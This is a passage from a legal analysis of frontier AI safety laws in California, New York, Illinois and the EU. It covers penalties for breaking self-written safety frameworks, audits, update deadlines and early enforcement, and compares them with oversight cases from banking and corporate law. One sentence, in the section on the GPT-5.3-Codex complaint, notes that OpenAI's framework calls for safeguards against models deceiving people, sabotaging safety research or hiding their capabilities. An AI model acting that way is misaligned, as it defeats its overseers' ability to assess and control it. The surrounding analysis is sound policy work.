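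### Failing to follow one's own framework

All three states penalise a large developer that does not comply with its own framework. In New York, section 1427 of the final text covers this breach, and the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* lists it among those that carry the million-dollar penalties. The governor's announcement in December 2025, in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, mentioned lawsuits only over missing reports and false statements, which made New York's position easy to misread at first.

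A developer's failure to follow its own framework is an unusual breach because the developer writes the rule. If it promises in the framework that outside experts will test every new model before release, it breaks the law by releasing one without the tests, even if the model turns out to be harmless. But it can avoid the breach by weakening the promise first, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification.

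The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, so a court could treat a test that ran two days late very differently from one that never happened. But the clause sets no minimum severity, so even a trivial departure from a detailed framework is a violation. A serious danger may not count as one if the framework does not mention it. The laws' main deterrents to vague or unambitious frameworks are the list of ten subjects and public embarrassment.

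### Illinois's start dates and audits

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect in two stages. From 1 January 2027, developers must publish model reports, report incidents, avoid misleading statements and not retaliate against whistleblowers. Large developers must also submit their summaries on internal use and register with the state's emergency management agency. The duties to publish and follow a framework, and to have it audited, begin on 1 January 2028.

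It is uncertain whether large developers can be penalised in 2027 for breaking their own frameworks. The penalty has no separate start date, and large developers already have frameworks because of SB 53, so Illinois's Attorney General could argue that it applies to those frameworks from the first day. A developer would reply that it cannot be penalised for breaching a duty that does not begin until 2028, which seems the better reading.

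Illinois was the first state to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). In California, amendments to SB 53 proposed in July 2025 would have required annual audits from 2030, a date meant to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, but the final version of the bill omitted this requirement.

Each large developer must hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but may make it read them on site and restrict note-taking. The auditor then reports on whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations, and assesses internal controls in detail, including whether the developer has given senior people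 responsibility for compliance and enough power to carry it out. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the Attorney General.

An audit makes it harder for a developer to keep a framework that exists only on paper, because an outsider compares the document with what staff do. It is less useful against a weak framework that staff do follow, because the auditor checks compliance with the act's requirements, and the act does not require the mitigations to be good enough. Developers also choose and pay their auditors, which gives auditors who want repeat work some reason to be lenient.

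Failing to have an audit carries the same penalty as the other main breaches. A bad audit result carries no penalty itself, but the Attorney General would learn from it what to investigate.

### New York's office in its financial regulator

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) administers New York's law. It is part of the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. DIGIT receives incident reports and the summaries on internal use, and will publish an annual report from 2028. Large developers pay for its work in proportionate shares.

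A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement names the company's owners and contacts, and the company must renew it at least every two years. The office that receives the statement does not judge whether the model is safe, so this is registration rather than licensing. If a company fails to file, or files false information and does not correct it, the office can fine it $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, after a hearing and without going to court. Illinois has the same daily penalty.

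DIGIT's power to make rules may matter more. It can consider requiring developers to report or publish more, such as information about what happened after an incident, and to send it their frameworks. The main penalty clause covers any document the law requires a developer to publish or transmit. If a court accepted that this includes documents required by DIGIT's rules, the office could add to developers' liability without a new statute. SB 53 gives no California agency a comparable power.

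The March 2026 amendment to New York's RAISE Act cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The earlier version would also have required developers to make unredacted safety protocols available to state authorities, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. The final text requires developers to keep the unredacted versions but gives the authorities no express right to see them.

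### The EU's duties and its Code of Practice

Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and have adequate cybersecurity.

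Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine a provider that breaks these rules intentionally or negligently. The EU therefore requires some fault, which the American states often do not, but failing to produce a compulsory document will usually be at least negligent. The fine depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. For any company with turnover above €500 million, the 3% limit is higher than the €15 million one.

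The EU AI Act does not penalise a developer simply for breaking its own framework, but the Commission must take a developer's commitments under the Code of Practice into account when it sets a fine. Signing the code does not change a developer's duties under Articles 53 and 55. A developer that does not sign must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying with them.

A signatory that ignored the framework it had given the AI Office would lose the benefit of the code, and the framework would be evidence against it. But the Commission would still have to show a breach of the act, for example that the developer had not properly assessed or mitigated a systemic risk. Following the code is good evidence of compliance but does not give complete immunity.

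Private persons have a small role. Under Article 89, a business that has built a product on someone else's model can complain to the AI Office that the provider has broken the act. According to Mondaq, a legal news service, a complaint does not determine liability, but a well-supported one can lead the office to open an inquiry.

### Enforcement so far

The EU acted first, when the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information under the act on 29 August 2026, 27 days after its enforcement powers took effect. Some of the requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Mondaq reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

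The office sent other requests to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks about compliance. The apparent lapse was a missing document, as in some of the financial cases. But a request is a preliminary step and does not mean the office has found that a company broke the law.

Article 101 allows fines for companies that ignore a request or give an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model. It can then require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. The power to restrict availability resembles one in American drug law, under which a procedural failure can keep a product off the market.

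In September 2026, New York announced Marc Gilman as its deputy director for the RAISE Act and DIGIT's first full-time hire, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. The state has since opened a portal through which large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must register by 1 January 2027. The Paypers reported that the state may take action against companies that fail to register, but that a spokesperson declined to explain how.

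The state also launched a research centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, which could weaken the plan.

On 17 November 2026, New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, created a unit for AI safety, standards, enforcement and transparency (ASSET), which will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act. The Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) describes it as apparently the first state enforcement team devoted solely to AI, and says the office was still recruiting lawyers for it. In September, James had asked workers at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal conduct through a confidential portal, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies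 Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push*.

SB 53 has been in force for almost a year, but American attorneys general suing over harm from AI have generally relied on broader consumer protection laws, The Legal 500 reports. Those laws apply to companies of any size and to harms much smaller than a catastrophe.

### Federal attempts to displace the state laws

President Trump's administration wants one national AI law instead of many state ones. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". States that did not comply also risked losing federal broadband money, according to Government Technology, a trade magazine. New York's governor still signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order.

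An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. The administration can sue a state or withhold some funding, but only a court ruling or an act of Congress can displace these laws. As of late November 2026, neither had displaced them. SB 53 was in force, and New York was preparing to register developers. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) called the three state laws a de facto national standard for reporting on safety and critical incidents. It also noted that the new majorities in Congress were promising federal AI legislation, so the position could change in 2027.

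The states have partly planned for this. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. California and New York can also let developers follow an equivalent federal rule on reporting incidents instead of the state's. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its whole act, but only if that standard includes independent audits at least as strict as those Illinois requires.

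A federal law that only required developers to report incidents might leave the rest of the state laws in place. One that prohibited states from regulating frontier models could remove the penalty for developers that break their own frameworks without replacing it. Even if Congress agreed on a "national standard", the effect on process-based liability would therefore depend on its wording.

### The four conditions from financial regulation

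Fines for poor procedure in finance depended on a written duty, a standard of adequacy, access to the firm's records, and a way to set penalties when there was no loss to measure. A written duty is the only one of these conditions that all four frontier AI laws clearly meet, although Illinois's duty to have a framework will not apply until 2028. Under California's law, a developer that publishes no framework today is in much the same position as a law firm with no policy against money laundering.

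The American laws are weakest in requiring developers' safety measures to be adequate. A bank's surveillance has to be effective and an investment adviser's policies have to be reasonably designed, but SB 53 has no such test for a framework. A developer could publish clear but very permissive limits, follow them exactly and face no penalty under the act. The legislature wrote in the act's findings that safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care", in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but it did not make due care a duty. The EU comes closer to financial regulation, because the Commission can object that a developer's mitigations or cybersecurity were inadequate even if the developer did everything it had promised.

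SB 53 also gives no authority a right to inspect a developer's internal records. The Attorney General must rely on published documents, confidential summaries, investigative powers under other laws, and employees who are willing to talk. If an employee responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents shows that a protected complaint contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can also make the developer pay a successful employee's legal fees. But if staff are loyal or haven't noticed the problem, a developer could break its framework for years without the state finding out.

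Illinois's auditors will partly fill this gap from 2028, though the state will ordinarily receive only a redacted report. New York could narrow the gap through DIGIT's rules. The EU already has the strongest powers, since it can demand documents and run its own tests on a model.

None of the laws requires a victim's loss to set a penalty. The American states consider the severity of the violation, and the EU considers its nature, gravity and duration. However, the American maximums are low. Closing the $260 million gap in the earlier worked example would take 260 violations a year at SB 53's maximum, or 87 at New York's rate for repeat violations. Even if all three states charged the maximum for the same repeated lapse, a total of $7 million each time, it would take 38 lapses a year. A single EU fine could close the gap if it were fairly likely to be imposed.

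The total penalty depends on how courts count violations, which none of the state laws explains. An inadequate framework that stays online for 200 days could be one violation or 200, and a framework that fails to cover five models could be one or five. Counting by the day would make the American penalties much larger. But New York and Illinois set a daily penalty only for failing to register, which suggests that their legislatures did not mean the million-dollar penalties to accumulate daily.

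## When an out-of-date safety framework or report becomes a breach

A court has to count violations only if there has been one, and an out-of-date document is not always a violation. Much depends on how it went out of date. There are four main ways:

- The developer changes its model and leaves the document as it was.
- The developer releases the model first and publishes the document later.
- Staff stop following the document, and the developer then rewrites it to match what they do.
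- The document is up to date, but its wording does not settle what the developer must do with a new model.

The American state laws are stricter about publishing late than about leaving an old framework unchanged.

### The update duties

The table lists the update duties under the three state laws, the EU's AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice.

| Source | Document | What triggers the duty | Deadline |
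|---|---|---|---|
| All three states | Framework | A year passes | Review it at least once a year and update it "as appropriate" |
| All three states | Framework | The developer makes a "material modification" to it | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days |
| All three states | Model report | Release of a new or "substantially modified" model | Before or at release |
| New York and Illinois | Registration statement | A set period passes, the model changes owner, or the information changes materially | Every two years (New York) or every year (Illinois), or sooner if something changes |
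| AI Act | Technical documentation | The documentation goes out of date | None stated |
| EU code | Framework | 12 months pass, or the developer has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate or that staff are not following it | Assess it, then update it "without undue delay" |
| EU code | Model report | The developer deliberately changes the model | Before releasing the change |
| EU code | Model report | Something else undermines the developer's case that the risk is acceptable | A reasonable time |
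| EU code | Model report on one of the developer's most capable models | Six months pass | Send an update to the AI Office, with some exceptions |

In California, the 30-day deadline runs from when a developer changes its framework, so a developer that never changes it cannot miss the deadline. A model report must be public by the time the model is. The report gives basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The reporting duty applies only when a developer makes a model available to others, so a new model that only its own staff use needs no public report.

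The yearly review is the weakest of the state duties because the penalty clause published by the California Legislature does not mention skipped reviews. The Attorney General would have to show that the lapse was also one of the breaches the clause covers. That would be easy if the developer's framework promised a yearly review, because skipping one would then violate the framework. Otherwise, the state could make the reasonable but untested argument that a framework written for last year's models no longer meets the act's requirement that it "applies to" the developer's current ones.

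The final texts from the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly repeat California's duties almost word for word. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, states that developers must update their frameworks annually, but the statute requires an annual review and an update only if appropriate. In Illinois, the framework duties don't start until 2028. Illinois also requires large developers to put the risk summaries in their model reports into a machine-readable format, which should make it easier to compare versions.

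The EU imposes the broadest duty. The European Union's *Article 53* requires providers to "draw up and keep up-to-date" technical documentation of a model's training, testing and evaluation results. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, but the duty remains in the European Commission's *Article 53*, which reflects the law as of 27 July. The AI Office sees the documentation only on request, so outsiders will rarely know whether it is out of date. Under the European Commission's *Transparency Chapter*, part of the Code of Practice, signatories update the documentation for each new version of a model and keep the old versions for ten years after the model's release. The office could therefore ask for several versions and check what the developer had written at each stage.

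The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets the code's deadlines for models with systemic risk. Missing a deadline weakens a signatory's claim to have complied with the AI Act, but is not automatically a breach of it. Signatories must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of each new framework within five business days of approving it. Each update also needs a version number, a date and a changelog that explains what changed and why.

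The code also requires developers to plan for their documents going out of date. In the model report, a developer must explain why it considers the risk acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would fail. If one of those conditions occurs, the developer must update the report. In its framework, the developer must estimate when it will have a model that passes the highest risk level any of its models has reached. If a model passes that level two years earlier than estimated, the developer would struggle to argue that its framework is still accurate.

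### What counts as a material change

Developers often change models after release by training them further, connecting them to new tools, or letting them work longer on each task. SB 53 does not define a "substantially modified" model, but it requires each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides whether it has modified a model enough to need a new report.

A developer could easily choose a bad method of measuring change without meaning to. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model solves 20% of the tasks in a hacking test and each monthly update adds three percentage points, so that it solves 50% after ten updates. If the developer treats a rise of ten points as substantial but compares each version only with the one before, it will never publish a new report. If it compares each version with the last one it reported on, it will need new reports at the fourth and eighth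 updates. The second method is better because readers of the old report want to know how the current model differs from the one described there.

A court would probably reject a definition under which nothing ever counted as substantial, because the duty comes from the statute, not the framework. But it might well defer to a developer that chose a sensible test and applied it consistently.

New tools are a harder case. A model that could only write text might become much more dangerous once it can run programs on a computer for several hours, even though its weights have not changed. A developer could plausibly argue that it has not modified the model and that SB 53 therefore requires no new report. The EU code explicitly treats a material change in what a model can do as a reason to update the report, and gives further training, access to additional tools and more computing power per task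 as examples.

Documents can also go out of date when the developer has changed nothing. Criminals might discover a new way around a model's safeguards, or researchers might show that a standard test misses dangerous abilities. Stelling and colleagues observe that new attack methods can require new safeguards even if a model's capabilities stay the same. Such a discovery can be a reason to update the model report under the EU code, but under the state laws a developer may be able to wait for its next yearly review unless its own framework requires an earlier one.

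The term "material modification", which applies to changes to the framework itself, is also undefined. A sensible test is whether the change could lead the developer to make a different decision about releasing, testing or protecting a model. Under this test, replacing "will pause" with "may consider pausing" would be material even though it changes only a few words, while reorganising the chapters would not.

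### A framework published 16 days late

Suppose that a large developer approves a material change to its framework on 20 March 2028, when all three state laws will be fully in force, and publishes the new version 46 days later, on 5 May. The deadline was 19 April, so the developer is 16 days late and has broken the 30-day rule in California, New York and Illinois, even if the new framework is better than the old one. If the developer has signed the EU code, it should also have given the AI Office a copy by 27 March. If the office first received the framework on 5 May, the copy was 39 days late.

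A state and a developer could disagree about when the 30 days began. If staff had been working to the new rules since 1 March, the state might claim that the developer changed its framework then, which would make publication 35 days late. The state laws define a framework as "documented" protocols, so the developer could reply that the framework did not change until it revised the document. The EU code counts from the date the framework receives the necessary internal approvals. This is clearer, although a company can delay the deadline by approving the document slowly.

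The four kinds of lag lead to different breaches. In each version below, the developer does something on 20 March and either has or has not corrected it by 5 May.

On 20 March, the developer releases an update that makes its model much better at finding security holes. By 5 May, it has changed neither its framework nor its model report. The 30-day rule doesn't apply, because the developer hasn't modified its framework. But if the update substantially modified the model, the developer needed a new report on 20 March and has been in breach of all three state laws since then. The old framework is a separate breach only if the developer had promised to update it in these circumstances, or if it no longer meets the statutory requirements. In the EU, out-of-date technical documentation would breach Article 53, and a signatory should have finished its new model report before releasing the update.

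**The document arrives late.** The developer releases a new model on 20 March and publishes a thorough report on 5 May. The report is 46 days late under the state laws, because their 30-day allowance applies only to frameworks. The EU code lets a signatory send its full report up to 15 business days late, here by 10 April, but only if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith and has received an interim report explaining why the risk is acceptable. Even with that extension, a report that reached the office on 5 May would be 25 days late.

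**Practice changes first.** In its framework, the developer promises that outside experts will test every new model before release. On 20 March, it releases a model without these tests. On 5 May, it approves and publishes a new framework without the promise, along with a justification. It published the new framework on time, but this does not undo its breach of the old one on 20 March. If it told customers in April that it was following its framework, it may also owe a penalty for a false statement.

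The result is less clear if the developer approves the weaker framework on the morning of 20 March, releases the model that afternoon and publishes the framework on 19 April. The developer has met the 30-day deadline and can argue that it was following its own framework, although nobody outside the company had seen it. The state would reply that the published framework should bind the developer until it publishes a replacement. The statutes do not settle the point, but the state has the better argument, because a duty to publish a framework is of little use if an unpublished version can override the published one.

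A framework's wording can leave it unclear whether a developer has broken the law. Suppose a developer reviewed its framework in February and published it on time. The framework requires extra safeguards for models with "high cyber capability and significant autonomy". On 20 March, the developer releases a model that is very good at hacking, but its tests of autonomy are inconclusive. The developer has missed no deadline, so whether it has broken any of the state laws depends on what its framework means and how sure it had to be about the model's autonomy. The first public complaint under SB 53 was about much the same problem.

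### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that chief executive Sam Altman said the model was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework calls for special safeguards against a model misbehaving on its own, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

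The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. OpenAI denied this. It said the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and that the extra safeguards were necessary only if high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had included this explanation in the safety report it published with the model. It also said the model had not shown long-range autonomy in its tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

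The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not be certain. OpenAI had acknowledged having no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on proxies, which test something related that is easier to measure. Its previous, less capable model had already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The group also argued that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him.

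California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation and does not appear to have since announced any action on the complaint. The claim that OpenAI broke SB 53 therefore remains an allegation.

If the case had gone to court, the judge would first have had to decide what the framework meant. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against whoever wrote it, which would favour the state, but they are also reluctant to penalise anyone for breaking an unclear rule, which would help OpenAI. Courts must interpret SB 53 "liberally" to achieve its purposes, but that provision does not mention developers' frameworks. OpenAI's strongest point would be that it published its interpretation with the model, before the complaint, although its case would be weakened most by the fact that it could have published the clarification earlier, in the framework itself.

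If the safety report only explained what the framework had always meant, OpenAI did not need to publish a new version of the framework. If the report changed that meaning, the change was arguably a material modification, in which case OpenAI had 30 days to publish a revised framework with a justification. A developer cannot easily avoid this requirement by calling a change a clarification, because a court would look at what the old text required.

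The state would have to prove a breach, so if the tests left it unclear whether the model had long-range autonomy, OpenAI would probably win under its own reading. The result would be different if the framework required safeguards unless OpenAI could show that the model lacked that autonomy. Developers write their own frameworks, so they can decide who benefits from such doubt. A cautious developer would require the safeguards whenever its tests were inconclusive.

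### The incentive to promise little

The main objection to penalising developers for breaking their own frameworks is that a company can avoid penalties by promising nothing definite. If OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had said only that the company "may consider" extra safeguards, the Midas Project would have had almost nothing to complain about. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Nolan that SB 53 sets a low floor, since a company can choose its own plan and change it when necessary.

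The objection becomes stronger as penalties rise. Suppose a developer expects a 5% chance each year of accidentally breaking a particular promise. If the penalty is $1 million, the promise costs it an average of $50,000 a year, which gives it little reason to delete the promise. With a $1.5 billion penalty, the average cost rises to $75 million a year, and the company's lawyers will want the promise removed. Raising the maximum penalty in SB 53 without changing anything else might therefore lead to worse frameworks.

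The scoring study by Stelling and colleagues, published in December 2025, is the best account of how little developers had committed to just before the penalties began. The researchers, at SaferAI, took their criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each company a score on each criterion, 780 scores in all, and supported each score with quotations, reasons and suggestions for improvement. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%.

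The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice any company had adopted on each criterion. This score, which they called the peer ceiling, was 54%, three times the median of 18%.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance of risk | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards and other treatment of risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

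The gap suggests that difficulty doesn't explain many of the missing promises, since at least one competitor has already made them. The ceiling is lowest for risk analysis, where the methods are still immature. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. A regulator would have trouble proving that a company had exceeded an "acceptable" level of risk if the company had never defined it.

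Stelling and colleagues also found revisions that weakened commitments or made them less specific, often without a clear justification. Several companies measure the risk of their models relative to what competitors have already released. If one company lowers its standards, the others can lower theirs without breaking any promise.

These scores measure whether a commitment appears in a document, so a company may be more or less careful in practice than its framework requires. Scoring also involves judgement, and the researchers chose a demanding standard based on industries with decades of experience. A framework that scores 18% may still comply with SB 53, which requires much less.

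The study also cannot show that penalties make frameworks vague, because the companies wrote these already vague documents before SB 53 took effect. Companies have other reasons to avoid firm promises, including uncertainty about which safeguards will work on models they haven't built yet. The incentive to promise little is still a serious concern, but showing that the law has made frameworks vaguer would require scoring the same companies again after a few years of enforcement.

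A developer can have good reasons to weaken a promise. It might drop a test that turned out to measure nothing useful, or replace a fixed list of safeguards with better ones. A law that punished every withdrawal would keep useless promises in place and make companies even more reluctant to make new ones. But these changes can be hard to distinguish from a company lowering its standards because a competitor is about to release a model.

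### Minimum content, published reasons and audits

One answer is to set a minimum for what a developer must promise. SB 53 partly does this by listing ten subjects a framework must cover. According to a California State Assembly analysis, committee amendments added capability thresholds to what a framework must include. A developer can no longer skip a difficult subject, but it can still write about it vaguely.

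The EU code is more demanding. For each of the main risks, signatories must set measurable risk levels based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. They must also describe the safeguards each level would require. A promise to take "appropriate" action at a "high" level of risk would not be enough. Developers that sign the code have already done much of the work of writing specific commitments, so they could include the same commitments in the frameworks they publish in America with little extra work. They may still choose not to, because breaking a published commitment is itself punishable in America.

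*Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), from the evaluation group METR, is a sample framework for an imaginary developer. It is based mainly on the EU code and partly on SB 53, and includes a section on updating model reports. A regulator could use a document like this as a benchmark and ask a developer why its own framework is less specific.

The required minimum content can also become outdated. From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the act's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer every year and recommend any changes. This review does not cover the ten subjects, so the legislature would have to add to them on its own initiative. It may have some industry support. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was asking for a stricter version of SB 53.

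All three states require developers to publish a justification for every material change to a framework. A developer can still drop a promise, but journalists, customers and employees can check the reason it gives. The justification must also be honest. If a developer says it removed a test because the test was unreliable, when it actually did so to avoid delaying a release, it may have made a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. That statement would be a breach even though removing the test was legal.

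However, the state laws do not require a good justification, so "We have simplified our approach" might be enough. They also don't require a changelog, so a developer could hide an important deletion among dozens of harmless edits. Requiring developers to list every commitment they had removed or weakened, with a separate reason for each, would take little effort and would address the difficulty Stelling and colleagues had in telling legitimate changes from weaker standards.

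Audits could reveal that a developer broke its framework before rewriting it. An outsider who reads only the new version may never learn that staff had ignored the old one for weeks, but Illinois's auditors will see internal records and could find out. They should also notice a skipped yearly review, which the penalty clause does not mention, because the review is one of the requirements they check. Under the EU code, developers do some of this checking themselves. Each time they assess their framework, they must record any failure to follow it since the last assessment, and why it happened.

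Audits do little when staff follow a framework that is itself vague, so audits and published reasons work best if the law also requires frameworks to have specific content. Of the four legal regimes, only the EU's currently comes close to combining all three, and it does so through a code that developers can decline to sign. Illinois will have audits and published reasons from 2028, but its framework requirements are no more specific than California's.

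## Weak oversight as a breach: monitoring, senior managers and boards

Even a specific, up-to-date framework does little good if nobody in charge checks that staff follow it. Weak oversight is a process failure by a safety team, an executive, a board or anyone else who is supposed to supervise a risk. It has four common forms: nobody is responsible for the risk, the people responsible don't get the information they need, they ignore warnings, or they have too few staff. An authority would need different evidence for each.

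| Lapse | Useful evidence | What it might look like at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is responsible | Job descriptions and approval records with no name against a task | Nobody has the job of deciding whether an update needs new tests |
| Information doesn't arrive | Board papers and minutes, compared with what staff knew at the time | Directors see how many alerts the monitors produced, but not that some monitors were off |
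| Warnings are ignored | Dated emails, reports and complaints with no decision or follow-up | Outside testers report a way round a safeguard, and nobody replies for two months |
| Too few staff | Backlogs, vacancies and refused requests for money | Three people are supposed to review 10,000 alerts a week |

Dinosaur Merchant Bank had the first three of these problems. Staff numbers are harder to judge, because a small team with good software may do better than a large one without it. A backlog is better evidence than a headcount, and one built up at Bank of America while it had too few investigators.

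It matters who received a warning and when. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* reports that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 and wrote that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". His statement is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that any particular executive ignored a warning. An email warning a named executive about a specific danger before a release would be much stronger evidence.

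### Britain's named senior managers

British law makes it hard for a bank to claim that nobody was responsible. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016, a bank's most senior managers need a regulator's approval, and each has a statement of responsibilities listing what they answer for. If the bank breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulator can ask whether the manager took the steps to prevent it that a competent person in that post would have taken, known as "reasonable steps". Parliament first passed a rule requiring managers to prove they had taken such steps, but replaced it before it took effect, so the regulator has to prove that they did not.

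Carlos Abarca was the chief information officer of TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers. TSB was moving from the computer systems of its former owner, Lloyds, to a new platform built by SABIS, the technology arm of its new owner, Sabadell. Abarca was responsible for managing the move and supervising SABIS. When TSB switched over on a weekend in April 2018, customers' data moved successfully, but online, telephone and branch banking each partly failed. The problems affected 1.9 million customers and took at least eight months to resolve.

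The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the safety and soundness of banks, fined Abarca five years later. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* to Abarca (2023), he had relied too heavily on a letter SABIS wrote about two weeks before the switch. In it, SABIS said it felt "comfortable" that its remaining tests would reveal nothing worrying and mentioned assurances from its own critical suppliers. All but one of the confirmations from SABIS and these suppliers referred to unfinished tests or tasks.

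Abarca did not ask for an updated letter once the tests were due to be complete, or check whether SABIS had questioned its suppliers' assurances. He told the board in a single paragraph that SABIS was ready and that its confirmation could be relied on. The board's papers did not include the letter. TSB had earlier moved a few services ahead of the main switch, and each move had run into problems, but Abarca had not made sure that the bank formally reassessed whether SABIS could do the job.

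Abarca was liable because he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB followed the rules on supervising suppliers. The PRA did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless, or had broken the rules deliberately, and he had played a key part in postponing the switch from its original date in November 2017. The PRA set the fine at 15% of his annual income of about £777,000, then took off 30% because he settled early, which left £81,620. TSB had paid the PRA and FCA a joint penalty of £48.65 million, according to the Bank of England.

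A manager can break the rule Abarca broke without causing harm, but the disruption prompted the PRA's investigation and was one of its reasons for choosing 15%. His case is therefore good evidence of how a regulator judges oversight, but not of how often it would fine a manager when nothing had gone wrong.

A similar rule would suit decisions about releasing AI models. Suppose an executive is responsible for confirming that a new model is safe to release. The testing team tells her it expects no problems in the cybersecurity tests it has yet to run, and she then tells the board that testing supports the release. She has made much the same mistake as Abarca by treating a prediction as a result. A regulator could fine her for it even if the model later passed the remaining tests.

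A regulator would have more trouble with less obvious mistakes. Banks have been replacing computer systems for decades, so the PRA had a fair idea of what a competent chief information officer does. There is much less agreement about how many tests a competent AI executive would demand, or how she should respond to an ambiguous result. For now, a reasonable-steps rule would work best for basic failures, such as not asking for test results or not telling the board about them.

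Personal penalties can also influence managers who expect to leave before anything goes wrong. Abarca left his post in August 2019, more than three years before he was fined. British regulators could fine him only because the bank had recorded his responsibilities. Without such a record, an AI executive could say that a committee was responsible for the decision, and each member could say that somebody else was handling it.

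### Directors' duty of oversight in the United States

American company law makes directors responsible for oversight too, but the standard is much easier to meet. The leading cases come from Delaware, where OpenAI and many other large companies are incorporated. In *Caremark* (1996), a healthcare company had paid about $250 million to resolve claims over its payments to doctors. The Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, said directors must make a good-faith effort to have a system for learning whether the company is obeying the law. Only a sustained or systematic failure to do so would make them liable.

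Shareholders can bring an oversight claim if directors never tried to set up a reporting system, or if they had one and consciously ignored its warnings. The Delaware Court of Chancery called the second type a "Red-Flags Claim" in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023).

For years, these claims almost never got past the first stage of a lawsuit. That changed with *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), after contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people. Shareholders alleged that the board had no committee on food safety, did not discuss it regularly and had no procedure for hearing about it from managers, who knew of several contamination problems. Blue Bell replied that it had followed food regulations and that its managers reported to the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court decided this was not enough because food safety was "mission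 critical" for a company that made only ice cream, so the directors had to make some effort to monitor it themselves.

In 2021 a judge let similar claims against Boeing's directors go ahead, after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. According to the shareholders, the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. The directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle the case. In both *Marchand* and *Boeing*, the courts were deciding only whether the claims could proceed, so they assumed the shareholders' allegations were true.

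Most other claims still fail, mainly because shareholders have to show bad faith. In this context, directors act in bad faith if they know they are not doing their job; doing it badly is not enough. Delaware allows companies to exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies do, but no company can exempt directors who act in bad faith. Courts also don't want to make directors pay whenever a business risk turns out badly.

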